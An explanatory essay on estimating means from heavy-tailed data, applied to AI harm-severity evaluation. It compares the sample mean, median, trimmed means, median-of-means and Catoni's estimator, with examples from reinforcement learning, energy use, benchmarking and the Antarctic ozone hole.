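The sample mean is unbiased, so its average over many repeated samples approaches the population mean. Under a heavy tail, though, most samples have means below the population mean, and a few have means far enough above it to offset the rest.

Sums of values with finite variance approach a normal distribution, so about half of large samples have a mean above the true mean. Sums of Pareto values with a tail exponent a between 1 and 2 approach a skewed stable distribution. *The lower tail problem for homogeneous functionals of stable processes* gives the probability that a draw from this distribution exceeds its mean as 1 − 1/a. The sample mean therefore falls below the true mean in about two thirds of large samples when a = 1.5, and in about 91% when a = 1.1.

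The missing part of the mean comes from values so rare that many samples contain none of them. The worst fraction p of conversations contributes a share p^(1 − 1/a) of the population mean. For a = 1.5, one conversation in 1,000 has a severity above 100, and these conversations account for 10% of the population mean of 3. About 37% of samples of 1,000 conversations contain none of them, and those samples average about 2.7. For a = 1.1, one conversation in 1,000 has a severity above 534, and these conversations account for 53% of the population mean of 11. Samples without any of them average about 5.

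Overestimates are rarer, but they have no upper limit. With a = 1.5 and 10,000 conversations, one conversation of severity 30,000 is enough to double the mean, and the chance of at least one that bad is about 1 in 500. Overestimates matter most to someone who averages rewards and wants to avoid overrating them. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) finds that the obvious precaution, subtracting a fixed margin from the sample mean, is inadequate for heavy-tailed data because a single outlier can outweigh the margin. Safety evaluators are usually more likely to get an average that is too low, and they can't tell from the sample that extreme values are missing.

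### Why "mean plus or minus standard deviation" misleads

A sample always has a finite standard deviation, even when the population's is infinite. When the tail index a is 1.5, the sample standard deviation grows roughly like n^(1/6), so an evaluator who collects 1,000 times as many conversations should expect it to be about three times as large. It doesn't converge as the sample grows, so it can't be used as an estimate of the population's spread.

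When the Pareto exponent a is between 2 and 4, the variance exists but is hard to estimate. Estimating it means averaging squared values, and squaring halves the exponent. At a = 3 the squares have an exponent of 1.5, so the sample variance converges as slowly as the mean does in the example above. In his book, Taleb therefore rejects the standard deviation for heavy-tailed data even where it exists in theory.

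Assistant A has a mean of 1.046 and a standard deviation of 31.6. A reader who sees "1.0 ± 31.6" would expect severities to spread from about −31 to 33. But no severity is negative, 999 of the 1,000 conversations score 10 or less, and the remaining one lies 31.6 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution would almost never produce such a value.

The standard error of A's mean is 31.6/√1,000, or 1.0, about as large as the mean itself. The two would be about equal whatever severity the evaluators had given the worst conversation, provided it dwarfed the others. When j equally severe events make up nearly all of the total, the standard error is about 1/√j of the mean, which is 100% for one event and 32% for ten. The harmless conversations add almost nothing to the precision.

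A's mean is 0.45 higher than B's mean of 0.6, but this difference is less than half a standard error. If A's true catastrophe rate were 1 in 2,000, its population mean would be 0.55, and B would be the worse assistant on average.

The standard error can also be far too small. Suppose the true rate of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and evaluators score a new set of 1,000 conversations. There is a 37% chance that the set contains no catastrophe. The mean is then about 0.046 and the standard error 0.018, which gives a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.08. The population mean is more than twelve times the upper end. Missing the extreme event lowers both the mean and the standard error, so the interval is narrowest when the mean is furthest below its true value.

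### The median and the fixed trimmed mean

The founders of robust statistics developed their remedy for unstable averages with a milder problem in mind. In Tukey's mixture of two normal populations, with variances 1 and 9, drawing even 10% of values from the wider population raises the variance of a single value only from 1 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. The mean then needs 80% more observations to be as precise as it would be with clean data. Huber quotes Tukey's conclusion that practical concern should focus on "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality", since larger departures would be noticed.

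Real measurements show similar losses of efficiency. Hampel cites an analysis of nine long series of careful measurements, whose errors resembled t-distributions with 5 to 9 degrees of freedom. These are symmetric bell curves whose tails follow power laws with exponents of 5 to 9. For such errors, the mean is 80% to 93% efficient and the standard deviation only 40% to 83%.

Both examples differ from harm data in two ways. Their variance is finite, so the mean loses only a constant factor in efficiency and its error still shrinks like 1/√n. Their distributions are also symmetric, so the mean, median and trimmed mean all estimate the same quantity.

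On Pareto data the median is also very stable. In a sample of 1,000 with a = 1.5, its standard error is about 0.033, so it estimates the population median of 1.59 to within a few percent. The population mean is 3, which is 42 standard errors away. More data would make the estimate of the median more precise but would not move it toward the mean.

The same is true of any trimmed mean that removes a fixed share. Its target is the average of the population between two quantiles:

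| Pareto exponent a | Mean | 5% trimmed mean | 25% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.38 | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 2.05 | 1.67 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 11.00 | 2.86 | 2.04 | 1.88 |

From the top row to the bottom, the mean rises more than sevenfold and the median by half. An evaluator who tracked only the median would see a moderate deterioration.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Hampel called it a fallacy to assume that the expected value is always the goal, since analysts often want a typical value from the bulk of the data. For harm, however, the expected value is useful because multiplying it by the number of conversations gives the expected total harm of a deployment. The median can't be used this way. Assistant A's median is 0, so multiplying it by a million conversations gives a total of 0, although at the observed rate those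 conversations would cause about a million units of harm.

Taleb objects to robust statistics on these grounds, arguing that a measure may not change after a tail event because it is uninformative. He makes an exception for clerical errors and advises checking whether an outlier is real. Tukey's practice was less one-sided than this criticism implies. Huber reports that Tukey thought it proper to use classical and robust methods side by side, and to think hard when they differ enough to matter. They always differ on lopsided data, so the analyst has to think about which quantity to estimate.

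### The interquartile mean in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers have adopted a fixed trimmed mean, and their reasons show when it is a good choice. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, often by playing video games. Researchers compare algorithms over a set of games and repeat each training run because the results vary by chance. According to Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, researchers usually do only 3 to 10 runs, and five runs on some 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor.

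To combine the games, researchers rescale the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. A few games with enormous scores can then dominate the mean. The median has the opposite defect, since an algorithm could score zero on nearly half of the games without lowering its median. The median is also noisy. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games and drew smaller sets of runs from the results. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement reliably and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. Small samples also biased the median. For one algorithm, the expected median with 5 runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of the algorithm's average lead over a competitor.

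Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean, which is a 25% trimmed mean. Researchers pool the scores from all games and runs, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. Its confidence intervals were much narrower than the median's for the same number of runs. The intervals come from a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws runs at random within each game and recalculates the summary. Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting the interquartile mean alongside a plot of the share of runs that exceed each score, which includes the discarded quarters.

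Recent papers still use the method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it with 95% bootstrap intervals, on the grounds that a mean with a standard error implicitly assumes light-tailed, symmetric scores. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also applies it to learning curves, removing the best and worst quarters of the runs at every time step.

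In a games benchmark, a huge score on one game is weak evidence of an algorithm's general ability, so discarding it loses little. Harm, unlike game scores, adds up across conversations. Assistant A's interquartile mean is 0 because it leaves out the top quarter of conversations, which contains all 20 harmful ones. Assistant B's is 0.7, higher than its ordinary mean of 0.6.

### Estimators that keep the mean as their target

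Since about 2010, statisticians have looked for estimators that resist extreme values and still converge to the population mean. This work began when they started judging estimators by how often they are badly wrong, rather than by average squared error. The sample mean is hard to beat on average squared error, but *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010), by the mathematician Olivier Catoni, found that it does much worse on the newer criterion.

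Let δ be the probability of failure that an evaluator will accept. If we know only that the standard deviation σ is finite, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the mean of n independent measurements lies within σ/√(nδ) of the population mean, except with probability δ. For the worst-case distributions, this bound can hardly be improved. For normal data, the error stays within σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n) with the same probability, and this bound grows far more slowly as δ shrinks. Statisticians call an estimator sub-Gaussian if its error has a bound of the same form as the normal one for every distribution with a finite variance.

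The simplest such estimator is the median-of-means. It works as follows:

1. Choose δ and set the number of blocks k to 8 log(1/δ), rounded up.
2. Divide the n values at random into k blocks of m = n/k values each.
3. Calculate the mean of each block.
4. Take the median of the k block means.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give the guarantee and a short proof:

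P(|estimate − μ| > 2σ/√m) ≤ e^(−k/8)

Here μ is the population mean. An extreme value affects only the mean of its own block. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block mean lies within 2σ/√m of μ with probability at least 3/4. The median of the block means can be further from μ only if at least half of the block means are. Each block mean is that far away with probability at most 1/4, independently of the others, so the probability that at least half of them are shrinks exponentially with k.

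Catoni's estimator keeps all the data together and limits the weight of large values. The sample mean is the number y for which the deviations x − y add up to zero. Catoni replaced each deviation with ψ(α(x − y)), where α is a small scaling factor and

ψ(t) = log(1 + t + t²/2) for t ≥ 0, and ψ(−t) = −ψ(t)

For small deviations, ψ(t) is almost equal to t, so ordinary values count about as much as they do in the mean. For large deviations, ψ(t) grows only logarithmically, from 4.1 at t = 10 to 13.1 at t = 1,000, so extreme values still affect the estimate, but less than they would affect the mean.

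The guarantees are easiest to compare as multiples of σ/√n:

| Failure probability δ | Sample mean, worst case | Median-of-means | Catoni, large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 10 | 12.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 14.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 21.0 | 5.4 |

The median-of-means guarantee is better than the sample mean's only when δ is below about 0.6%, so it offers no improvement for an ordinary 95% interval. Catoni's guarantee is better at every level in the table and matches the formula for normal data, but the estimator needs the variance, or an upper bound on it, to set α. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) notes both points when comparing the two estimators for bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and must avoid being misled by a lucky draw. Robust estimators are still being applied to these problems,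 as in *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (2025).

A trimmed mean can also estimate the ordinary mean if the share of values trimmed shrinks as the sample grows. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, proved that a trimmed mean is sub-Gaussian when the number of values removed from each end depends only on the confidence level. For 99% confidence, that number is log(4/0.01) rounded up, or 6. An evaluator would remove 6 values from each end of a sample of 1,000 or a million, whereas a 5% trimmed mean would remove 50,000 from each end of the larger sample. With a = 1.5, the six highest values hold about 8% of the expected total among 10,000 conversations and 2% among a million, so the estimate approaches the mean as the sample grows. Oliveira and colleagues concede that the constants in some of their bounds are too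 large for practical use.

All three estimators require the evaluator to choose δ in advance, and a different choice gives a different estimate from the same data. Lugosi and Mendelson reproduce a proof that no estimator avoids this dependence on δ if finite variance is the only assumption.

### What remains slow when the variance is infinite

The guarantees so far assume a finite σ, which the Pareto population with a = 1.5 does not have. Lugosi and Mendelson also cover populations in which only the average of |X − μ|^r is finite, for some r between 1 and 2. The error of the median-of-means is then at most a constant times

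(log(1/δ) / n)^(1 − 1/r)

A Pareto population satisfies the condition for every r below a. The error therefore shrinks almost as fast as n^(1/a − 1), which is the plain mean's rate. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* (2023) extends Catoni's estimator to the same setting. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on this rate for all populations that meet the condition. Robust estimation does not reduce the 1,000-fold data requirement at a = 1.5 or the 10^11-fold requirement at a = 1.1.

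Demanding higher confidence widens the error bound much less for the median-of-means than for the plain mean. With a = 1.5, lowering the failure probability δ from 1% to 0.01% widens the plain mean's possible overestimate by a factor of about 100^(2/3), or 22. The same change doubles log(1/δ), which widens the median-of-means bound by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26.

A faster rate requires a stronger assumption, such as that the whole population is Pareto. Taleb recommends estimating the exponent a by maximum likelihood and inserting it into the formula a/(a − 1) for the mean. Under the Pareto assumption, the standard error of a is a/√n, so the estimate improves like 1/√n even when the variance is infinite. With 1,000 values and a true exponent of 1.5, a typical 95% interval for a is 1.41 to 1.59, which implies a mean between 2.7 and 3.5. With a true exponent of 1.1, the interval is 1.03 to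 1.17, which implies a mean between 7 and 32. The method also depends on the power law continuing beyond the largest observation, which the data cannot confirm.

### Why rare harms vanish from the estimates

These estimators can fail on safety data even when the data don't follow a power law. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 has a severity of 1,000 and the rest have a severity of 0. The population mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 31.6. An evaluator collects 10,000 conversations and divides them into 40 blocks of 250, which gives a confidence of 1 − e^(−5), or 99.3%.

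The probability that a block of 250 conversations contains at least one harm is 1 − 0.999^250, or 22%. On average, about 9 of the 40 blocks contain one, and the other 31 have a mean of 0. The median of the block means is above 0 only if at least 20 blocks contain a harm, which has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The estimate is therefore almost certain to be 0, even though the assistant causes a catastrophe once every thousand conversations on average.

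An estimate of 0 does not contradict the guarantee. With blocks of 250 conversations, the permitted error is 2 × 31.6/√250, or 4.0, and the estimate is wrong by only 1. But that permitted error is four times the mean the evaluator wants to measure. Reducing it to the size of the mean would take about 4,000 conversations per block, enough for four expected harms in each, or 160,000 conversations across forty blocks.

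The other estimators do better or worse on the same data, depending on what the evaluator puts into them. If the 10,000 conversations contain exactly ten harms, the results are as follows:

| Estimator | Estimate (population mean 1) |
|---|---|
| Sample mean | 1.00 |
| Catoni at 99% confidence, correct variance of 999 | 0.91 |
| Trimmed mean, 6 values removed from each end | 0.40 |
| Catoni at 99% confidence, assumed variance of 1 | 0.19 |
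| Median-of-means, 40 blocks | 0 |
| 5% trimmed mean | 0 |
| Median | 0 |

The sample mean is the best of the seven estimators here. Its standard error is 0.32, and it would be 0 only if no harm occurred, which has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Catoni's estimator comes close when the evaluator supplies the right variance, but that variance depends almost entirely on how often the harm occurs and how severe it is, so anyone who knew it would have little left to estimate. The lightly trimmed mean is too low, but its error shrinks with more data. A million conversations would contain about 1,000 harms, and removing six of them would change the estimate by less than 1%, although the 5% trimmed mean would still be 0.

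Lugosi and Mendelson prove that every estimator, however clever, has some population on which its error exceeds σ√(log(1/δ)/n) with a probability of at least δ. Their proof uses two populations much like these data. Both consist almost entirely of zeros, but a small share of the values is c in one and −c in the other. If the rare values are rare enough, a sample has a fair chance of containing only zeros, and any estimator must then give the same answer for both populations. In *Optimality in Mean Estimation*, Dang and Song (2023) found that no reasonable estimator beats the sub-Gaussian rate by more than a constant factor on any distribution, even an easier one, however large the sample.

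Grading errors worsen the trade-off. Oliveira and colleagues also allow for a share ε of corrupted values by removing an additional εn values from each end. Suppose an automated grader may wrongly give the top severity to one conversation in 1,000. With 10,000 conversations, the evaluator must then remove 10 + 6 = 16 values from each end. If the sample contains ten real harms and the grader makes no mistakes, trimming removes all ten and the estimate is 0. When errors could be as common and as extreme as real harms, trimming enough to guard against the errors also removes the harms. The evaluator can avoid this only by reading the 16 highest-scoring conversations, which would take about a morning.

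## What is lost when extreme events are trimmed away?

Whether trimming loses anything depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. To forecast the total harm of a deployment, an evaluator multiplies the mean severity by the number of conversations. A median or trimmed mean cannot replace the mean, because the same median is compatible with almost any total. If the severity of assistant A's worst conversation were 10 instead of 1,000, the total would fall from 1,046 to 56. If it were a million, the total would rise to 1,000,046. The median, both quartiles and the 5% trimmed mean would be 0 in all three cases.

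An assumption about the tail can replace the information lost by trimming, but the result then depends mostly on that assumption. If severities follow an exact Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail exponent a, the median is 2^(1/a), so the median determines the mean. A median of 1.88 implies a mean of about 11, and a median of 1.80 implies a mean of 6.6. A 4% drop in the median therefore lowers the mean by 40%, and the middle of the data can't show whether the power law continues into the tail.

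Health economists face the same problem with medical costs, because many patients cost little or nothing and a few cost a great deal. Medical statisticians traditionally handled such data with rank-based methods. Mihaylova, Briggs and colleagues (2010) covered 97 papers in *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs* and noted wide agreement that policy makers need the population mean. They warned that trimming can substantially bias estimates of that mean. Trimming is based on the assumption that some of the highest values are contaminated, but the highest medical costs are usually real.

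A hospital study, *Cost-Effectiveness of Pantoprazole to Prevent Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Mechanically Ventilated Patients*, used both medians and means. When a drug had several suppliers, the researchers took the median price to limit the influence of unusual prices, which are a poor guide to what a hospital will pay. For the total cost per patient they reported the mean, because multiplying it by the number of patients gives the full amount that must be paid, including for the most expensive patients.

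### How much of the total lies in the tail

For a Pareto population, a short calculation gives the share of all harm that the worst share p of conversations causes. Let h be the severity that a share p of conversations exceeds. Then h^(−a) = p, so h = p^(−1/a). The values above h again follow a Pareto distribution, scaled up by h, so their average is h times the population mean. Since they make up a share p of the conversations, their share of the total is

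p × h = p × p^(−1/a) = p^((a−1)/a)

The formula holds only for a above 1.

| Pareto exponent a | Worst 20% | Worst 5% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 22% | 10% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 37% | 22% | 10% |
| 1.16 | 80% | 66% | 53% | 39% |
| 1.1 | 86% | 76% | 66% | 53% |

An exponent of 1.16 corresponds to the "80/20 rule", which comes from Vilfredo Pareto's observation that 20% of the population owned 80% of the land in Italy. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, point out that the rule can be applied again within the top 20%, and so on. If 20% of people own 80%, then 4% own 64% and 0.8% own 51%, so the top 1% own about 53%.

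*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the same formula for wealth, but its exponent equals a + 1. Its figure for the United States is equivalent to a = 1.1, so the richer half of the population holds 94% of the wealth. If harm followed the same distribution, all the conversations below the median would cause only 6% of the harm.

Cutting off the worst 5% of conversations removes more than a third of the harm at a = 1.5 and about three quarters at a = 1.1. Measuring the lost share directly from the data usually gives too low a figure, because most samples lack the rarest and largest values. Taleb and Douady simulated this for a = 1.1, where the true share of the worst 1% is 65.8% of the total. In samples of 1,000 values, the worst 1% held 40.5% on average, and even in samples of 100 million, they held only 60.7%.

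The measured share also tends to rise as the record gets longer, so harm can seem to be growing more concentrated even when the assistant has not changed. Splitting the record makes the bias worse, so an evaluator who calculates the share for each month and averages the results should expect a lower figure than the pooled data would give.

### When the ranking reverses

Assistant A is safer than assistant B by the median, but B is safer by the mean. If the observed rates continued for a million conversations, A would cause 1,046,000 units of harm and B 600,000, although A's true rate is very uncertain because one conversation accounts for 95.6% of its harm. Trimming even one value from each end removes that conversation and makes A look safer by the mean too.

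Each ranking is correct for a different purpose. Someone about to have a single conversation will probably fare better with A. If we randomly choose one conversation from A and one from B, A's is less severe 59% of the time, more severe 1% of the time, and equally severe otherwise. The developer, its insurer and the regulator have to deal with the total severity, which is lower for B.

We may still need different data to describe the typical user than to describe the typical conversation. Suppose each user has 1,000 conversations a year and catastrophes occur at random. About 63% of A's users would then have at least one catastrophic conversation in a year. The median user's yearly total would be above 1,000 with A and about 600 with B, so B would be safer by the median as well. The median starts to favor B at 693 conversations per user, where the chance of a catastrophe with A passes one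 half.

The median is a good measure of how much energy a typical AI prompt uses. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours, less than watching nine seconds of television. They chose the median because energy use per prompt is skewed, and a few very demanding prompts would raise the mean above what most users' prompts use. Mytton accepts that choice in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, but objects that Google left out figures such as the 90th and 99th percentiles, an omission that could hide the worst-case load.

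The median also does not determine Gemini's total electricity use. Multiplying 0.24 watt-hours by a billion prompts gives 240 megawatt-hours, but the true total is higher if the mean exceeds the median. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median fell 33-fold in one year, but for the same reason this does not show how far mean consumption per prompt fell. They also cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours. If "average" here refers to the mean, comparing that figure with Gemini's median would be a mistake even if both companies had measured the same equipment.

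For some questions, neither the mean nor the median is adequate. *Unusual Events*, a University of Texas at Austin page on common statistical mistakes, gives the example of buying an air conditioner, where the average summer temperature does not show how much cooling a house needs on the hottest days. Likewise, a mean severity of 1.046 could come from one catastrophe or from minor harm in every conversation. A developer who must avoid catastrophes altogether needs to know how often severity passes a dangerous level.

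### When the median itself is unstable

The median can be a poor choice even for summarizing typical values. Bernstein (2025), in *Robust statistics for rejection-sampling timings*, shows this with the number of fair coin flips needed to get the first head. Half of all attempts need one flip, a quarter need two, an eighth need three and so on, which gives a population median of 1.5. The median of a large sample is almost always 1 or 2, with about equal probability, depending on whether slightly more or slightly less than half of the values are 1, so collecting more data does not stabilize it.

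Altering a tiny share ε of the data can also move the population median from 1.5 to 1 or 2. Hampel's influence curve divides this change by ε, so the curve has no upper limit here. The median's breakdown point of 50% guarantees only that a small share of bad data cannot move the median arbitrarily far.

Bernstein encountered the problem while measuring the speed of cryptographic software. Interruptions such as incoming network packets inflate some timings, so his benchmarking project reported medians and quartiles from the start. But some programs, like the coin flipper, repeat a random step until it succeeds. In one program that generates encryption keys, the main step succeeds on 28.9% of attempts, so 49.4% of runs need at most two attempts. This is so close to half that the sample median depends on luck. In 93 runs it was about 270 million processor cycles, while the population median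 was about 320 million. Even with 10,000 runs, the sample median would reflect two attempts instead of three about one time in eight.

Bernstein proposes "stabilized quartiles" rather than a return to the mean, which the interruptions would still distort. Stabilized quartiles are averages over three stretches of the sorted data, from 1/8 to 3/8, from 3/8 to 5/8 and from 5/8 to 7/8. For the coin flips they are 1, 1.5 and 2.5. Their breakdown points are lower than those of ordinary quartiles, at 12.5% for the outer two and 37.5% for the middle one.

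The instability seems to be rare in practice. The middle stabilized quartile differed from the median by more than 1% in only 5,902 of about 2.5 million sets of timings from one computer, but the largest difference was 40%.

Severity scores with few distinct values can produce the same jumps. If 49% of an assistant's conversations have severity 1 and the rest 0, the median of a sample of 1,000 has about a 25% chance of being 1. A stabilized median would change gradually as the share of harmful conversations passed one half, but it would not help with rare harms. All three stabilized quartiles are 0 for assistant A because each leaves out at least the most severe eighth of the conversations.

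### Measurement errors and real events

The best argument for trimming is that extreme values may be wrong, which is a serious concern with automated grading. Suppose that one output in 10,000 is harmful, with a severity of 1,000, and that all others have a severity of 0. A judge model flags every harmful output, but it also gives a score of 1,000 to one in every 1,000 harmless outputs. Among a million outputs, it flags about 100 harmful ones and 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the flagged outputs are harmful.

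| Method | Estimated mean severity (true value 0.1) |
|---|---|
| Mean of the judge's scores | 1.1 |
| 5% trimmed mean of the judge's scores | 0 |
| Mean after people have reviewed all 1,100 flags | 0.1 |

The plain mean is eleven times too high, so an evaluator is right to distrust it. But trimming removes the real harms along with the false alarms. The trimmed mean would still be 0 if real harms were ten times as common, so a developer judged on it would have no incentive to prevent them.

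The evaluator could instead subtract the expected number of false alarms, which gives 1,100 − 1,000 = 100 real harms. This works only if the evaluator knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If that rate were 10% higher, at 1.1 per 1,000 outputs rather than 1, false alarms alone would account for all 1,100 flags.

Reviewing the flags avoids this problem. At 15 minutes each, 1,100 flags would take one person 275 hours, or about seven working weeks. A random sample of 200 flags would take 50 hours and contain about 18 real harms, which gives an estimate of 100 in total with a standard error of about 20. That may be precise enough for a risk estimate, but about 82 real harms would be among the 900 flags left unread. A developer who wants to warn the affected users or fix the causes has to review all 1,100 flags.

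Neither reviewing the flags nor trimming can correct for harms that the judge misses. If the judge caught only half of 100 harms, the reviewers would find 50 and the estimate would be half the true value. The judge has already scored the missed harms 0, so trimming the highest scores cannot recover them.

### The Antarctic ozone readings

In the 1980s, a satellite recorded extremely low ozone over Antarctica, and atmospheric scientists had to decide whether the readings were errors or a real event. In May 1985, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large fall in springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay. Many people wondered why NASA, which had been measuring ozone from its Nimbus-7 satellite since 1978, had not announced the discovery first.

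According to the popular explanation, NASA's software had discarded the evidence of the Antarctic ozone hole. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, says that researchers programmed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and found the low ozone values only when they searched the full record. Pukelsheim had heard a version among statisticians in which the software used robust statistical methods that suppressed the low readings. He asked NASA about it and printed the reply from Richard McPeters, the head of its Ozone Processing Team, in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990).

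McPeters wrote that the ozone software was designed so that "data are never just thrown out". It flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead, because nobody had reliably measured values that low before 1983. This fixed range check used no median or trimmed mean. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains that the software calculated ozone using 21 standard atmospheric profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process readings far outside that range.

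The team processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984 and noticed a sudden rise in flags. After ruling out a fault in the satellite, the scientists compared its readings with those of a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The ground readings were wrong because the station's staff had used the wrong wavelengths. New readings from the South Pole in October 1984 agreed with the satellite. In an interview in *Discovering the ozone hole* (Hansen, 2012), Pawan Bhartia recalled that by December 1984 the team was highly confident that the hole was real. That month the team submitted an abstract to a conference in Prague, where Bhartia presented the first satellite map of the hole in August 1985.

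Much of this account comes from NASA scientists with a reputation to defend, and the sources disagree on whether the processing took place in June, July or August 1984. The abstract, which Gavin Schmidt (2017) reproduced in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, is stronger evidence than their memories. Schmidt, a climate scientist who had often repeated the popular version, concluded that poor communication between research groups caused much of the delay. One of Farman's co-authors wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites confirmed the low readings, but the letter went to a centre that did not process the satellite data.

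Farman was more critical. In an oral history interview, which a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, he recalled that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and that nobody had been told. He thought a simple note of how much data NASA had disregarded each month would have raised the alarm. But he agreed that NASA knew about the low ozone before May 1985 and had not deleted the readings.

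A trimmed mean would have hidden the ozone hole far more thoroughly than the range check did. The hole lasted about two months a year and lay mostly over Antarctica, which covers less than 3% of the globe. The affected readings were well under 5% of a year's data, so a 5% trimmed mean would have left out nearly all of them. NASA's scientists could investigate because they had kept and counted the flagged readings.

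AI developers can do the same with a judge's flags. If the usual number is 1,100 per million outputs, a month with 1,400 is about nine standard deviations above it, which is far too large a rise to be chance. The 5% trimmed mean would be 0 that month, as it is every other month.

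## Does the five-number summary hide extreme events?

The five-number summary always includes the worst event, because its fifth number is the maximum, whereas a trimmed mean leaves out the worst events. For assistant A the five numbers are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1,000. But the summary doesn't show how values are distributed between the upper quartile and the maximum, a range that covers a quarter of the data. If 249 of A's conversations had been catastrophes of severity 1,000 and the other 751 harmless, the five numbers would be the same.

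### Tukey's box plot and its fences

One of Tukey's plots shows some of the values between the quartiles and the extremes, which the five-number summary leaves out. According to Kafadar's *Boxplots*, Tukey's 1977 book first defined a "box-and-whisker plot" and then a "schematic plot", which later became known as the box plot. In both, a box runs from the lower to the upper quartile, with a line at the median. The whiskers of the box-and-whisker plot extend to the minimum and maximum. Those of the schematic plot stop earlier, and every value beyond them has its own mark.

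Where the whiskers stop depends on two pairs of limits, which Tukey called fences:

inner fences: Q(1/4) − 1.5 × IQR and Q(3/4) + 1.5 × IQR

outer fences: Q(1/4) − 3 × IQR and Q(3/4) + 3 × IQR

IQR is the interquartile range. Each whisker ends at the most extreme value within the inner fences. Tukey called values beyond the inner fences "outside" and values beyond the outer fences "far out". In the sleep data, the quartiles are 1.0 and 1.8, so the upper fences are at 3.0 and 4.2, and the patient who slept 4.6 extra hours is "far out".

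Tukey chose the fence multipliers 1.5 and 3 without deriving them from a theory. The preliminary edition of his book used 1.0 and 1.5, and his later coauthor Hoaglin recounts that nobody calculated how the fences perform on different distributions until after 1977. According to Hoaglin, Tukey wanted to call attention to unusual values for investigation, not to give a formal rule for declaring them outliers. MedCalc's software manual, *Construction of a Box-and-Whisker plot*, notes that Tukey did not use the word "outlier" for these values. Tukey's 1993 retrospective, *Exploratory Data Analysis: Past, Present, and Future*, lists among the principles of his earlier book that an appearance can deserve attention without being statistically significant.

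Many later users have treated the fences as a test for bad data. *When Tukey meets Chauvenet* (Lin, Zhang and Tong, 2025) proposed a box plot whose multiplier depends on the sample size, and tried it on 18 years of civil service pay rises in Hong Kong. For junior staff, Tukey's lower fence was at −0.53% and flagged nothing. The new fence was at 0.25% and flagged three years with a rise of 0%. The paper calls these years "contaminated data", but the figures are correct. The government froze pay once during the global financial crisis and twice during the COVID-19 pandemic. The flags were useful for finding these freezes, and an analyst who deleted the flagged years would have removed the freezes from the data.

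### How many values lie outside the fences

The share of values outside the fences can be calculated for any known distribution. For a Pareto population, the quartiles are (4/3)^(1/a) and 4^(1/a), so the upper inner fence is

2.5 × 4^(1/a) − 1.5 × (4/3)^(1/a)

For a = 1.5 this is 4.48, and the share of values above it is 4.48^(−1.5), or 10.5%.

| Population | Above the upper inner fence | Above the upper outer fence |
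|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.35% | 0.0001% |
| Exponential | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Pareto, a = 4 | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 10.5% | 6.1% |
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | 12.0% | 7.8% |

None of these populations contains a single error. With a = 1.5, an evaluator who deleted everything above the inner fence would delete 47% of all harm, and with a = 1.1, 82%. *Outlier detection and a tail-adjusted boxplot based on extreme value theory* (2019) gives the same 7.3% for a = 4 and concludes that the box plot is often wrongly used to detect outliers. (It also gives 16% for a = 1, where the formula yields 12.5%.)

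The number of flags grows in proportion to the sample, so a large test always produces many. *Tails and probabilities for p-outside values* (2019) therefore recommends comparing distributions by the probability that a single value falls outside the fences, not by the number that do. Even this probability is an unreliable guide to how heavy the tail is. Lin and colleagues drew 50,000 values from a skewed but light-tailed chi-square distribution and 50,000 from a symmetric, heavy-tailed t-distribution. Tukey's fences flagged 1,102 values in the first sample and 1,104 in the second.

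Their own fences flag far fewer values because the multiplier rises with the sample size, so that a normally distributed sample of any size has an average of 0.5 flagged values. The two samples of 50,000 had 106 and 90. This adjustment also fails when the tails are heavy. For a million conversations the multiplier is about 3.2, and with a = 1.5 the fence would still flag about 57,000 of them.

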